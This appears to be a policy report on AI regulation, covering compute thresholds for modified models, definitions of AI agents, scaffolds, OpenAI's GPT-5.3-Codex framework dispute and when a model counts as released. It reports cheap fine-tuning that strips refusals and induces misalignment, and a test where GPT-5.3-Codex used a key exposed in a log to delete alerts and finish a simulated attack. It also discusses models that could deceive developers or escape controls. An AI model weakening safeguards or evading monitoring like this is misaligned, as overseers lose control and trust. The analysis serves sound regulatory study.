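The one-third rule is based on the premise that the more compute a company uses to modify a model, the more the model changes. The Commission describes this premise as an expectation, and several experiments provide evidence against it.

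In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), an unintended behaviour reached a rate of 63.4% in a model with 32 billion parameters after fine-tuning. Checks of the training data for keywords and meaning had predicted 0%. In the same study, fine-tuning two smaller models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, took between about half an hour and two hours on a single A100 chip. The Commission estimates compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time, the peak speed and the share of that speed in use. With the speed and 50% utilisation that it assumes for an A100, the longest of these runs comes to

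1 × 7,371 seconds × 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP

B's compute would be enough for about 4,500 such runs. M is about 40 times larger than these models, but B could still do about a hundred runs on it.

Medical advice can shift in the same way. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample report on a model that recommended urgent care in 29.0% of cases before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterwards. Nobody had examined the intermediate checkpoints, so it was unknown whether the shift was gradual or sudden.

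Modifying a model can unintentionally weaken its safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary public dataset of instructions and answers, and its rate of harmful responses to dangerous requests rose from about 6% to about 32%. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a narrow coding task. The model then gave hostile or otherwise misaligned answers to selected unrelated questions about 20% of the time.

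Some evidence also supports the Commission. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* cites research in which fine-tuning mostly enhanced abilities a model already had and rarely changed the underlying ones. Compute may therefore be a reasonable guide to whether a modifier has given a model new abilities, since these tend to take a lot of compute to add, but it is a poor guide to whether the model will use the abilities it already has. If M contains a lot of knowledge about pathogens but was trained to refuse questions about them, B could weaken the refusals without adding any knowledge.

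The Commission's underlying test does mention systemic risk, so a modification that removed M's refusals might count as significant. The one-third threshold is also only "indicative", so the Commission could treat a modifier below it as a provider. But B cannot know when the Commission would do so.

### Who answers for B's model

The European Commission set a high threshold so that most developers could build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". Small firms benefit most, because a business with a dozen employees could hardly carry out a systemic-risk assessment of M. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the threshold now and expects the number to grow as modifiers use more compute.

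That is a good reason to spare B most of a provider's duties, but a weaker reason to base the line on compute, which does not measure a company's size. A multinational bank that fine-tuned M with B's budget would get the same exemption. Under *Recital 109* of the EU AI Act, small companies should already have simplified ways to comply, and a modifier's duties should be limited to the modification. A lower line would therefore burden a small firm less than it first appears, at least for models without systemic risk.

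Below the line, A remains the provider of M, and B is the provider of whatever AI system it builds. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the two providers can be separate companies with separate obligations. The Commission's reasoning implies that A can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should allow for them in its risk assessment. A can certainly foresee that some customers will weaken M's refusals, but it is much less likely to foresee which customers will do so or what else in M their data will change.

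Hacker and Holweg use the example of a company that fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hate speech. If the company is not a provider, nobody has to test the version that people are using. The company has no duty to evaluate it, the original provider did not do the fine-tuning and may not know about it, and the Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply to an ordinary chatbot.

A could try to deal with this by contract. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests licence terms that restrict the kinds of fine-tuning a customer may do and make the customer pay if its breach leads to a fine for the provider. Such terms would give A some control over B, but A would write them mainly to protect itself, and B would have to test its version only if A chose to require it.

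Someone injured by B's model may still be able to sue B. Under the EU's revised product liability rules, which member states have until December 2026 to put into national law, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. The rules cover death, injury, and damage to consumers' property or data. Hacker and Holweg want "substantial modification" to mean the same thing here as in the AI Act. If courts used the one-third threshold, B would avoid liability under these rules too. They don't have to use it, because the Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to liability law.

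Hacker and Holweg would decide which company caused the harm by running the original and modified models on the same inputs. In the medical example, a patient who was wrongly told to stay at home could cite the fall from 29.0% to 10.8% as evidence that the modification caused the harm. National tort law covers other harms, such as defamation. But people can bring these claims only after someone has been hurt, and the chance of being sued may not persuade a small firm to run tests it does not know how to run.

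### Better tests for a modification

The most direct alternative is to measure how much the model's behaviour has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, describe two ways to do this in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The first compares capability profiles. Testers estimate each model's level in four broad cognitive domains and add up the differences:

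d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

Here the a's are the original model's levels and the b's are the modified model's. If M had levels of 6, 5, 5 and 4 and B's version had 6, 5, 5.5 and 4, the distance would be 0.5. When several modifications move each ability in a consistent direction, their distances add up to the distance between the original model and the final version, so this measure can detect a gradual change.

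The second compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions and corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose M and B's version each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Two unrelated models with those scores would agree on about 65% of the questions, including shared mistakes (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3). If M and B's version agree on 90%, κ is about 0.71, where 1 would mean identical answers. They are therefore not interchangeable, despite having the same score.

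Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because breadth makes a model general-purpose. In B's case, these profiles would miss the main danger, since a version of M that no longer refused harmful requests could have exactly the same abilities as before, and so a distance of zero. They suggest adding a profile of the model's propensities, or what it tends to do, but leave that for later work. They also set no threshold for either measure, because they consider that a policy choice. B could therefore use their framework to measure how far its version had moved from M, but not to determine whether it was now a provider.

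They would accept compute as a cheaper substitute for testing if experiments showed that it predicted the measured change for a given method of modification. Doing the experiments first seems right, but the Commission set its one-third threshold before anyone had done them.

Hacker and Holweg keep the one-third compute threshold but add a second test for modifications below it. They rank modifications from prompts and settings, through document search and custom chatbots, to fine-tuning and finally distillation. For any of these, the modifier would carry out a "consequence scan", a structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier who found a major new risk would be a provider regardless of compute. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the scan, while fine-tuning on hate speech would fail. Connecting an unchanged model to a nuclear agency's documents might also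 fail.

This comes closer to the purpose of the law, but it relies on B to find the problem. The GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment used harmless data, so checking only the data would have missed the loss of safeguards, and B would need to test the model itself. Hacker and Holweg would require testing in many cases, though they recognise that small companies that modify models may lack the skills to do it.

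They would also make B a provider if it marketed its version under its own name, as the Act does for high-risk systems. Calling it "B-GPT" would give B a provider's duties, while an invented name such as "UnicornGPT" would not. This test is easy to apply, but the name has no bearing on the model's risks.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on purpose instead. A company that substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider and needs a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) proposes criteria for applying this test, including new functions that create new risks and significant changes in performance, bias or robustness. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members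 include Apple and Microsoft. The paper warns against treating routine updates as substantial modifications. Regulators could instead check periodically whether small changes had added up to a substantial one.

Under these rules, B's compute is irrelevant. B becomes the provider of a high-risk system if its product ranks job applicants, even if B never fine-tuned M, but not if the product answers questions about late deliveries. Schnurr points out that "substantial modification" fits general-purpose systems badly, because nobody has assessed them for one intended purpose against which to compare a change. The Act also doesn't seem to directly require a modifier to tell the original provider what it has done. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028.

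The table applies each test to three versions of B's project.

| Test | B trains M on ordinary customer records | The same training also weakens M's refusals | B's product ranks job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's one-third line | Not a provider | Not a provider | Not a provider of the model |
| Pacchiardi and colleagues, capability profile | Probably the same model | Probably the same model | Probably the same model |
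| Pacchiardi and colleagues, individual answers | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold and questions | Depends on the threshold |
| Hacker and Holweg | Probably not a provider | Provider, if B finds the risk | Provider of a high-risk system |
| AI Act's rules for systems, as Schnurr describes them | No high-risk duties | No high-risk duties | Provider of a high-risk system |

The middle case is the hardest for all of them. A limited duty might suit it better than either full provider status or none. Anyone who supplied customers with a fine-tuned version of a systemic-risk model could be required to rerun a standard set of tests for refusals and dangerous abilities, and to report any large change to the original provider. That would cost B far less than a systemic-risk assessment. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers duties of this sort, including a ban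 on fine-tuning with data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. A ban would be simpler to state than a testing duty, but it would do nothing about fine-tuning that weakened refusals by accident.

### Derivatives in American law

California's vetoed SB 1047 explicitly addressed modified models. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that, under the bill's final version, fine-tuning a covered model would have produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. B's fine-tuning used 1/6,000 of that compute threshold. For M, the threshold is close to the EU's, but it was fixed, while the EU's rises with the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the EU's threshold would be about eleven times higher than SB 1047's.

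The bill had a separate term, "covered model derivative", for copies of a covered model, including copies combined with other software. The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives created an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. If M had met the bill's cost test, A would have shared responsibility for the product that B built on it. This closed the gap that Hacker and Holweg identify, but it made A answer for changes it might never see. Critics thought this would discourage developers from publishing their weights.

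California's current law has no term for derivatives and no separate threshold for companies that modify models. A company can qualify as a frontier developer only through the compute it uses or plans to use itself, so B has no duties under the law, and A's transparency report does not have to cover B's changes.

Dividing the work between companies could leave a large model without a frontier developer. Suppose one company pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and sells the weights to another, which adds 4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The finished model has the same total as M. On a plain reading of California's law, neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. In the EU, the second company would take on the full duties for a model with systemic risk, because it used 57% as much compute as the first.

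New York's RAISE Act, in the form the legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, also treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. Such a clause could miss a model like A's small distilled one. Training that model and generating the text that M wrote for it take about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 620,000 chip-hours on H100s at the speed and 50% utilisation that the European Commission assumes. At $2.50 an hour, this would cost about $1.5 million, well below the threshold.

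Hacker and Holweg would treat any distilled model as new, with the company that distilled it as the provider. They would also presume that a model distilled from one above a compute threshold has inherited its capabilities, unless there is evidence otherwise. That would cover A's small model without setting a minimum cost, but a regulator would first have to establish where the training data came from. This may be difficult if a competitor collected M's answers without permission.

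### Open weights

If B fine-tunes M through A's service, A can inspect the data, test the result and cut B off. A can do none of this if it publishes M's weights. Anyone can then copy the weights, change them and pass them on, and A cannot recall the copies or find out what people have done with them.

Publication also changes who counts as the modifier, because B would now hold the weights itself and would clearly be the one modifying M. B's fine-tuning would still be far below the one-third threshold, so the EU rule leaves the clearest gap where the original developer has the least control.

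The AI Act relaxes some documentation duties for models under free and open-source licences, but not for models with systemic risk, so A would keep its full duties after publishing M. For smaller open models, Orrick warns that contractual limits on modification could conflict with the exemption, which requires a licence that lets people modify and redistribute the model freely. The Commission does allow proportionate safety terms that restrict use in areas of significant risk. A has more freedom to add restrictions than a small open developer, because M does not qualify for the exemption anyway, but enforcing those restrictions against strangers could be difficult.

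A could also state clearly that nobody may distribute or use M in the EU. If another company then built M into a product and sold it there, the Commission would treat that company as the provider of M, even if it had not changed any of M's parameters. It would have to summarise training data it had never seen and assess the systemic risks of a model it did not train. A company could therefore have all the duties of a model provider without changing M, even though one that changes M slightly may have none.

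SB 1047 made one allowance for the limits of a developer's control: developers had to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies and derivatives they controlled. For published weights, the useful safeguards have to come before release. Because fine-tuning can weaken refusals cheaply, A should assess what M can do without refusals and decide on that basis whether to publish the weights.

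## What counts as an AI agent

Company B can also change what M does without modifying its parameters. Suppose B connects M to its email, its accounts and a payment service, and tells it to deal with the overdue invoices. Most engineers would call the result an agent, but a lawyer might mean something else by the word. "Agent" has at least four meanings, and a rule can fail to regulate what its drafters intended if readers understand the word differently.

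### Four meanings of one word

An engineer who calls a model "agentic" usually means that it is good at doing long tasks without step-by-step direction, an ability that comes largely from training. "Agent" can also mean a system made up of a model, a scaffold, tools and often some memory of earlier work. A's coding agent is an agent in this sense, even when nobody is using it.

When people say that a hundred agents are working on a problem, they are counting running copies. The 30,000 agents that Anthropic ran simultaneously on its internal platform were presumably copies of a few systems built on a few models.

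In the oldest meaning, the legal one, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and can commit that person to a contract. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot be an agent in the full sense, but the law covered programs that act for people long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent" and lets such programs form contracts between the parties that use them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

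Different rules need different meanings.

| Meaning | Example | Rules that need it |
|---|---|---|
| An ability | M can finish a long task without direction | Deciding whether a model belongs in the most advanced class |
| A system | A's coding agent, with its scaffold and tools | Safety assessment, design requirements |
| A running copy | One session working on one customer's files | Shutdown orders, incident reports |
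| A representative | The agent that chases B's debts for B | Disclosure of the principal, contracts, duties of loyalty |

A US proposal uses the last of these meanings. *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a June summary from Senator Warner's office, describes a draft bill that would give AI agents a duty of loyalty to their users and limit the agents' commercial use of users' data. Users could switch agents without losing access to certain online platforms. A duty of loyalty makes sense for a representative but not for a model, because a buyer's agent and the seller's might both run on M's parameters. A court could enforce the duty only against a person or company, most naturally the one that supplies the agent.

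### Definitions now in use

The EU has no legal definition of an agent. The European Commission explains in its official guidance page, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, that people use the term for different kinds of artefact. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually counts as a system because it has some form of interface. The Act's rules for models and systems therefore both apply. The Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient, but calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

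On the same page, the minimum condition for an agent is that it can take in information from its environment, process it, and act in ways that may affect that environment. By this condition alone, a spam filter that moves messages to another folder would be an agent.

Singapore's definition is narrower. Its framework, launched in January 2026, covers agents that independently plan, reason and take autonomous actions to achieve objectives "on behalf of users", according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. This excludes the spam filter, which does not plan. The definition also combines two of the four meanings, a system that acts and a representative that acts for someone. The exact wording matters little, because compliance is voluntary and organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

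In the same month, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on the security of "AI agent systems", which it described as able to take autonomous actions that affect real-world systems or environments. The description does not include planning for a user, which suits a project about security because a hijacked agent is dangerous whoever it was supposed to serve.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, covers agents without using the word "agent". Its definition of an AI system includes any software or tool that "operates autonomously" by using AI. Congressman Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presented the bill partly as a response to autonomous "agentic" systems.

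| Text | Must it plan? | Must it act on its surroundings? | Must it be autonomous? | Must it act for someone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's minimum condition | No | Yes | No | No |
| Singapore's framework, as Conventus Law summarises it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US standards institute's description | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act, autonomous tools | No | No | Yes | No |

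The choice of meaning matters under the Kill Switch bill, which would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. At $2.50 an hour for an H100 chip, M's training would cost about $155 million, so M qualifies, and an agent built on M probably does too. If one running copy of A's coding agent interfered with an instruction to shut it down, A would have to report the incident within 15 days. But the bill would require A to be able to stop the technology from running, end users' access, or suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use. Stopping M would halt every product built on it, and suspending the account would halt all of that customer's other agents.

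The incident concerns a running copy, but most of the remedies apply to a system or a customer. The detailed rules could fix this, since the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider more graduated measures when writing them. They could sensibly also require companies to be able to identify and stop a single running copy.

### When an agent must disclose itself

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this requirement to agents that can interact with the person instructing them or with anyone else during a task, such as by making a booking or negotiating a contract. Such an agent must disclose that it is AI and whom it is acting for.

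B's invoice agent must identify itself as an AI agent acting for B if it emails a customer's bookkeeper, but not if it only exchanges data with the customer's payment agent and nobody intends the results to reach a person. Often the provider cannot tell in advance which will happen, so it must build the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. The agent should also identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports its results.

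A separate duty requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) explains that the duty applies to agent actions that produce content people can perceive, but not to the agent's intermediate steps. B's agent would have to mark the letter it sends, but not the notes it made while deciding what to write.

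The rule on naming the principal is hard to apply when B buys a finished agent from A. A has the duty because it is the provider, but only B knows whom each copy is working for. A can build in a field for the principal's name and refuse to run the agent until someone fills it in, but it cannot check every name. The article places no matching duty on B, so if B entered a false name, A would be responsible, at least under this article.

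The duty to name the principal also has a thin legal basis. The article requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The duty comes from the guidelines, which are not binding, and a provider could argue in court that the Commission has added to the Act. When the Commission approved the text in July, it said in the *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all language versions were ready.

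The guidelines also weaken the Commission's claim that it can manage without a definition of "agent". A chatbot only has to disclose that it is AI, while an agent also has to disclose whom it represents. A provider whose chatbot can search the web and book a table needs to know whether it counts as an agent, but the term has no legal definition. The simplest fix would be to drop the term and require any system that deals with outsiders on someone's behalf to disclose whom it represents.

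### Whether agents need a category of their own

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) defends the EU AI Act's lack of a definition of "AI agent" as a deliberate choice. The Act regulates systems by their functions, so lawmakers do not have to amend it whenever engineers find a new design. It still covers agents, because they meet every part of its broad definition of an AI system.

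Most agents also share one basic design, a language model that calls tools, but they differ in the field they work in, the actions they take and the people whose rights those actions affect. An agent that ranks job applicants is a high-risk system under the Act, while one that answers questions about orders mostly has to disclose that it is an AI and comply with privacy law. A category called "agents" would not help an official tell the two apart, and a company could try to leave it by adding a confirmation button that users press without reading.

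This is a good argument against a new category, but it is less successful as a defence of the existing rules. The most obvious problem is that an agent's tools and reach can change after assessment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company first launched the cloud version of Codex, its coding agent, with no network access during tasks. Users wanted more freedom, and they can now decide for each project which sites, if any, the agent may visit. People who run Codex on their own computers can also approve commands outside the sandbox, the isolated space that normally confines it. A provider can deal with this by assessing the widest settings it allows, but that is much harder if users can connect any software they like.

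Agents also complicate the Act's high-risk rules, which depend on a system's intended purpose. A sells its coding agent for programming. If a manager at B tells it to rank job applicants from a folder of CVs, B may become the provider of a high-risk system. In that case, the law can at least attach to the manager's decision. But if the manager only asks for help filling a vacancy, the agent might rank the applicants as one step of its own plan, without anyone having chosen the high-risk use. A could tell the agent never to rank applicants, but it would need a similar instruction for every other use on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

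Several parties may supply an agent's parts. B's invoice agent might consist of A's model M, a free scaffold written by volunteers, a payment company's tool and B's own instructions. A remains the provider of M, and B is the provider of the agent. The volunteers have no transparency duties, because the Commission's guidelines exempt free and open-source components that are not themselves AI systems. B is therefore responsible for the whole agent, though it wrote only a small part of it. This is defensible because B chose the combination, but B may know little about how the scaffold handles a failed payment.

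It is also unclear when a customer who buys a finished agent becomes a provider. The guidelines describe the seller as the provider when customers can use the product "without the need for modifications or additional components". Customers ordinarily use an agent by connecting new tools to it, and each tool is arguably an additional component.

These difficulties would all remain if the Act defined "agent". They call for more specific duties, such as keeping a current list of the tools an agent can use and the actions it can take without approval. Nannini and colleagues similarly advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, rather than put their effort into classifying its architecture.

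### Agents that drift

An agent's behaviour can shift even if its tools and parameters stay the same. Suppose a recruitment agent keeps notes on which candidates managers reject. After six months, the notes may lead it to rank older applicants lower, even though the model, system prompt and tools have not changed since the provider assessed them. Nannini and colleagues call this runtime behavioural drift. The provider has to decide whether the drift is adaptation that the original assessment anticipated or a substantial modification that requires a new assessment.

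They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the AI Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace its drift. The reasoning is persuasive, though limited. A provider can hardly show that its agent is still accurate or that people can oversee it without knowing how the agent behaves now and why it behaves differently from the assessed version.

The conclusion depends heavily on the word "untraceable", though. The recruitment agent's provider could log every note the agent stores, have it rank the same 200 invented applications each month, and clear its memory if the ranking moved too far. The provider could also describe those limits in the original assessment, so that changes within them would count as planned. The monthly test could miss a shift if the invented applications didn't include the kind of candidate the agent had begun to treat differently. Still, for an agent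 like this, the conclusion in effect requires records and repeated tests. It is a much more serious obstacle for agents that rewrite their own instructions or build their own tools, because a provider might have a full log and still not understand it.

### How much the scaffold adds

These concerns would matter less if a scaffold only gave people a convenient way to use abilities that the model already had. But a scaffold can make the difference between failing at a task and completing it, and simple arithmetic shows how. Suppose a task has 20 steps and M gets each step right 95% of the time. If a single mistake ruins the task, M completes it with probability

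0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

Now suppose the scaffold checks each step and gives M one more try when it fails. If the check catches every mistake and the second try is as good as the first, the chance of getting a step right rises to 1 − 0.05², or 0.9975, and M completes the task with probability

0.9975^20 ≈ 0.95

The parameters are identical in both cases.

Real differences can be nearly as large. In late 2025, researchers at Princeton tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, which asks an agent to reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. The model scored 42% in the researchers' own scaffold and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. But a more elaborate scaffold does not always help. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in early 2026 that Claude Code and Codex had no clear advantage over its own general-purpose scaffolds on its tasks.

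Comparisons between models can therefore mislead if the scaffolds differ. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex inside OpenAI's Codex software and ran GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older model, in its own harness. The older model succeeded in 100% of the simulated network attacks and the newer one in 86%. These figures don't show how much of the gap is due to the model and how much to the software around it.

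What an agent can do also depends on what it can access. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex had to break into a simulated network without setting off too many alarms. It set off too many, but then found a key in a log that the testers had exposed by mistake, used it to delete the alerts, and finished the task. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model kept trying similar methods and failed.

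METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, has the same dependence on the scaffold. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has a model attempt each task several times in a scaffold, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time the task takes a person:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. With a two-hour horizon and β equal to 1, the model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon refers to human working time, and an agent may finish a two-hour task in five minutes. It is often misread as the time for which an agent can run on its own.

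A law could use a time horizon as a threshold for autonomy, which would capture progress that a count of training operations misses. The law would have to specify the scaffold, the tasks and the success rate, since each affects the result.

### What to assess when the scaffold decides

Suppose M is harmless in A's chat app but can break into well-defended computers when it runs in a scaffold with security tools. Assessing only the chat app would correctly show that the app is harmless, but it would make M seem harmless too. Assessing M only in its most dangerous scaffold would make the app seem dangerous when it is not.

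The assessment that matters depends on who controls the scaffold. If outsiders can get M's parameters, or can send M unlimited requests through A's service, they can build their own scaffold, and A has to consider what M could do in the best scaffold available. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, partly takes this approach. One of its tests for the highest level of cyber risk is based on what a "tool-augmented model" can do. When OpenAI placed its model Astra at that level in September 2026, it explained in *Path to Astra* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access".

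A and B could reasonably divide the work. A would test M in the strongest scaffold it can build and publish the conditions under which it considers M safe, such as no unsupervised network access. B would then check that its agent stays within those conditions and run further tests only if it did not. Each company would therefore examine what it controls. The main weakness is that scaffolds improve, so a developer's strongest scaffold this year may be ordinary next year. A would have to repeat the tests even if it never updated M.

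### Degrees of autonomy

If autonomy comes in degrees, a law could grade it instead of asking whether something is an agent. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 has a scale that runs from no automation through assistance and partial, conditional and high automation to full automation, in which a system performs its entire mission without outside intervention. The level above that is for systems that change their own goals or intended domain of use. Nannini and colleagues regard this top level as science fiction. The AI Kill Switch Act comes close to treating it as a practical risk, because it defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

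In 2025 Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed a scale based on the user's role. The table shows how it applies to B's invoice agent.

| User's role | What happens at B |
|---|---|
| Operator | A clerk decides what to do and asks the agent for a draft |
| Collaborator | The clerk and the agent share the work and can take over from each other |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks the clerk for advice |
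| Approver | The agent works alone but needs consent for certain steps, such as refunds |
| Observer | The agent does everything, and the clerk can watch or stop it |

A scale like this lets duties increase gradually. B might need no special safeguards while its clerk is an operator, a log once the clerk only approves, and automatic spending limits once the clerk only observes. The scale also removes the incentive to argue that a product falls just short of being an "agent".

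Autonomy is a poor measure of danger on its own, though. A system that helps a person design a pathogen one question at a time is more dangerous than an agent that chooses music all day without supervision. The OECD's 2026 typology of agentic systems, as Nannini and colleagues describe it, considers autonomy together with adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact. Another problem is that a user can move from approver to observer by changing one setting, so the provider would have to assess the highest level of autonomy that its product permits.

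Both scales describe how much independence a system has in use. A regulator may also want to know how much a model could handle if someone gave it that independence. OpenAI's critics raised that question in early 2026, when a safeguard seemed to depend on the answer.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's frontier law, which holds large developers to their own frameworks. According to Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the allegedly missing safeguards were those against a misaligned model, one that might deceive its developers or sabotage their work.

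The Midas Project and OpenAI disagree about one row of a table in the framework. The row's last column lists the safeguards for High cyber capability, including safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. A neighbouring column describes the risk that such a model could escape OpenAI's technical controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The Midas Project took the misalignment safeguards to depend on cyber capability alone. OpenAI says they depend on cyber capability and long-range autonomy together, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy.

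OpenAI conceded in the system card that its wording was ambiguous and that readers could think the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy. It promised to make its intended meaning more explicit. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for the kind of safeguards report at issue, because the monitoring took place after the model had acted. So the two sides disagreed mainly about whether the framework required the safeguards, and much less about whether OpenAI had them.

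The critics have the better reading of the text. The safeguard guidelines column contains no condition about autonomy, though a reader would expect to find one there. Nathan Calvin of Encode found no ambiguity, and Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which sets out the Midas Project's view, reports that Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. OpenAI's reading has some logic, because the misalignment safeguards are there to stop a model from acting against OpenAI on its own initiative, and a model that cannot work independently for long is less likely to manage that. This explains why OpenAI might have wanted the condition, but OpenAI did not write it next to the safeguard.

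OpenAI's reply also depends on a fact about long-range autonomy that it could not establish. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. Nolan reported that OpenAI had only its proxy tests and its own experts' judgement as evidence.

The other evidence in the card is mixed. Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations, which supports OpenAI. But OpenAI credited the model with better long-horizon autonomy after it completed 80% of the company's own simulated attacks, and US government testers saw it still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. High cyber capability also overlaps with autonomy. One way to reach it is to automate an attack from start to finish against a reasonably well-defended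 target, and a model that could do that would seem to have much of the autonomy in question.

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had High cyber capability, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. It also had no definitive way to measure autonomy, yet it treated that ability as absent. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy, the safeguards would have been necessary even on its own reading.

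A court would have to decide whether OpenAI broke the law, which allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California's attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February. In August, after the incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework and that it had extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give its more capable models tools. Tool access is a much easier trigger to check than long-range autonomy, because engineers know whether they have given a model tools, but there is no settled test yet for how independently it could use them.

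## When a model counts as released, and the rules for use inside the company

The safeguards that critics found missing for GPT-5.3-Codex were meant to cover its use inside OpenAI, but most duties in frontier AI laws begin when a developer gives outsiders access. In the invented case, company A used M internally for two months. Suppose it then gave vetted partners their version and began selling M to the public a month later. Each law's definition of release determines which of these steps matters.

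### What counts as release

In the EU, a model counts as released when a company places it on the market. "Placing on the market" is a term from product safety law that means making something available on the EU market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. According to the European Commission, a company can place a general-purpose model on the market by offering a download, a chatbot or access over the internet, or by copying the model onto a single customer's servers. The Commission also counts a model that the company supplies to no one else but uses for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

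Under California's statute, which the legal research service Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer "deploys" a frontier model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has nearly the same definition but covers only interstate or foreign commerce.

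The table applies these definitions to people who might get hold of M.

| Who has M | Has A placed M on the EU market? | Has A deployed M under the American texts? |
|---|---|---|
| The public, through an app | Yes, if A offers the app in the EU | Yes |
| Vetted partners who use M in their own work | Yes, if A supplies any of them in the EU | Yes |
| Preview users who mainly report faults | Probably, if any are in the EU | Probably not |
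| A government tester | Probably not | No |
| Contractors who grade M's answers for training | Probably not | No |
| An outside law firm that drafts A's contracts with M | Possibly, if it is in the EU | Probably |
| A's own staff | Depends on what they use it for | No |
| Thieves who copied the weights | No | No |

Preview access is hard to classify because the American definition depends on the main purpose of the access, and a partner might both use M to repair its own software and send A notes on M's mistakes. A writes the contract, so it could call the arrangement an evaluation. What the partner does with the results is better evidence than the contract, because a partner that ships the repaired software to customers is using M.

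Leaving out testers is sensible, because otherwise A would take on new duties by cooperating with officials. Contractors are harder to classify, because people A hires to grade M's answers are helping to develop it, while the law firm is a third party using M, even though all its work is for A.

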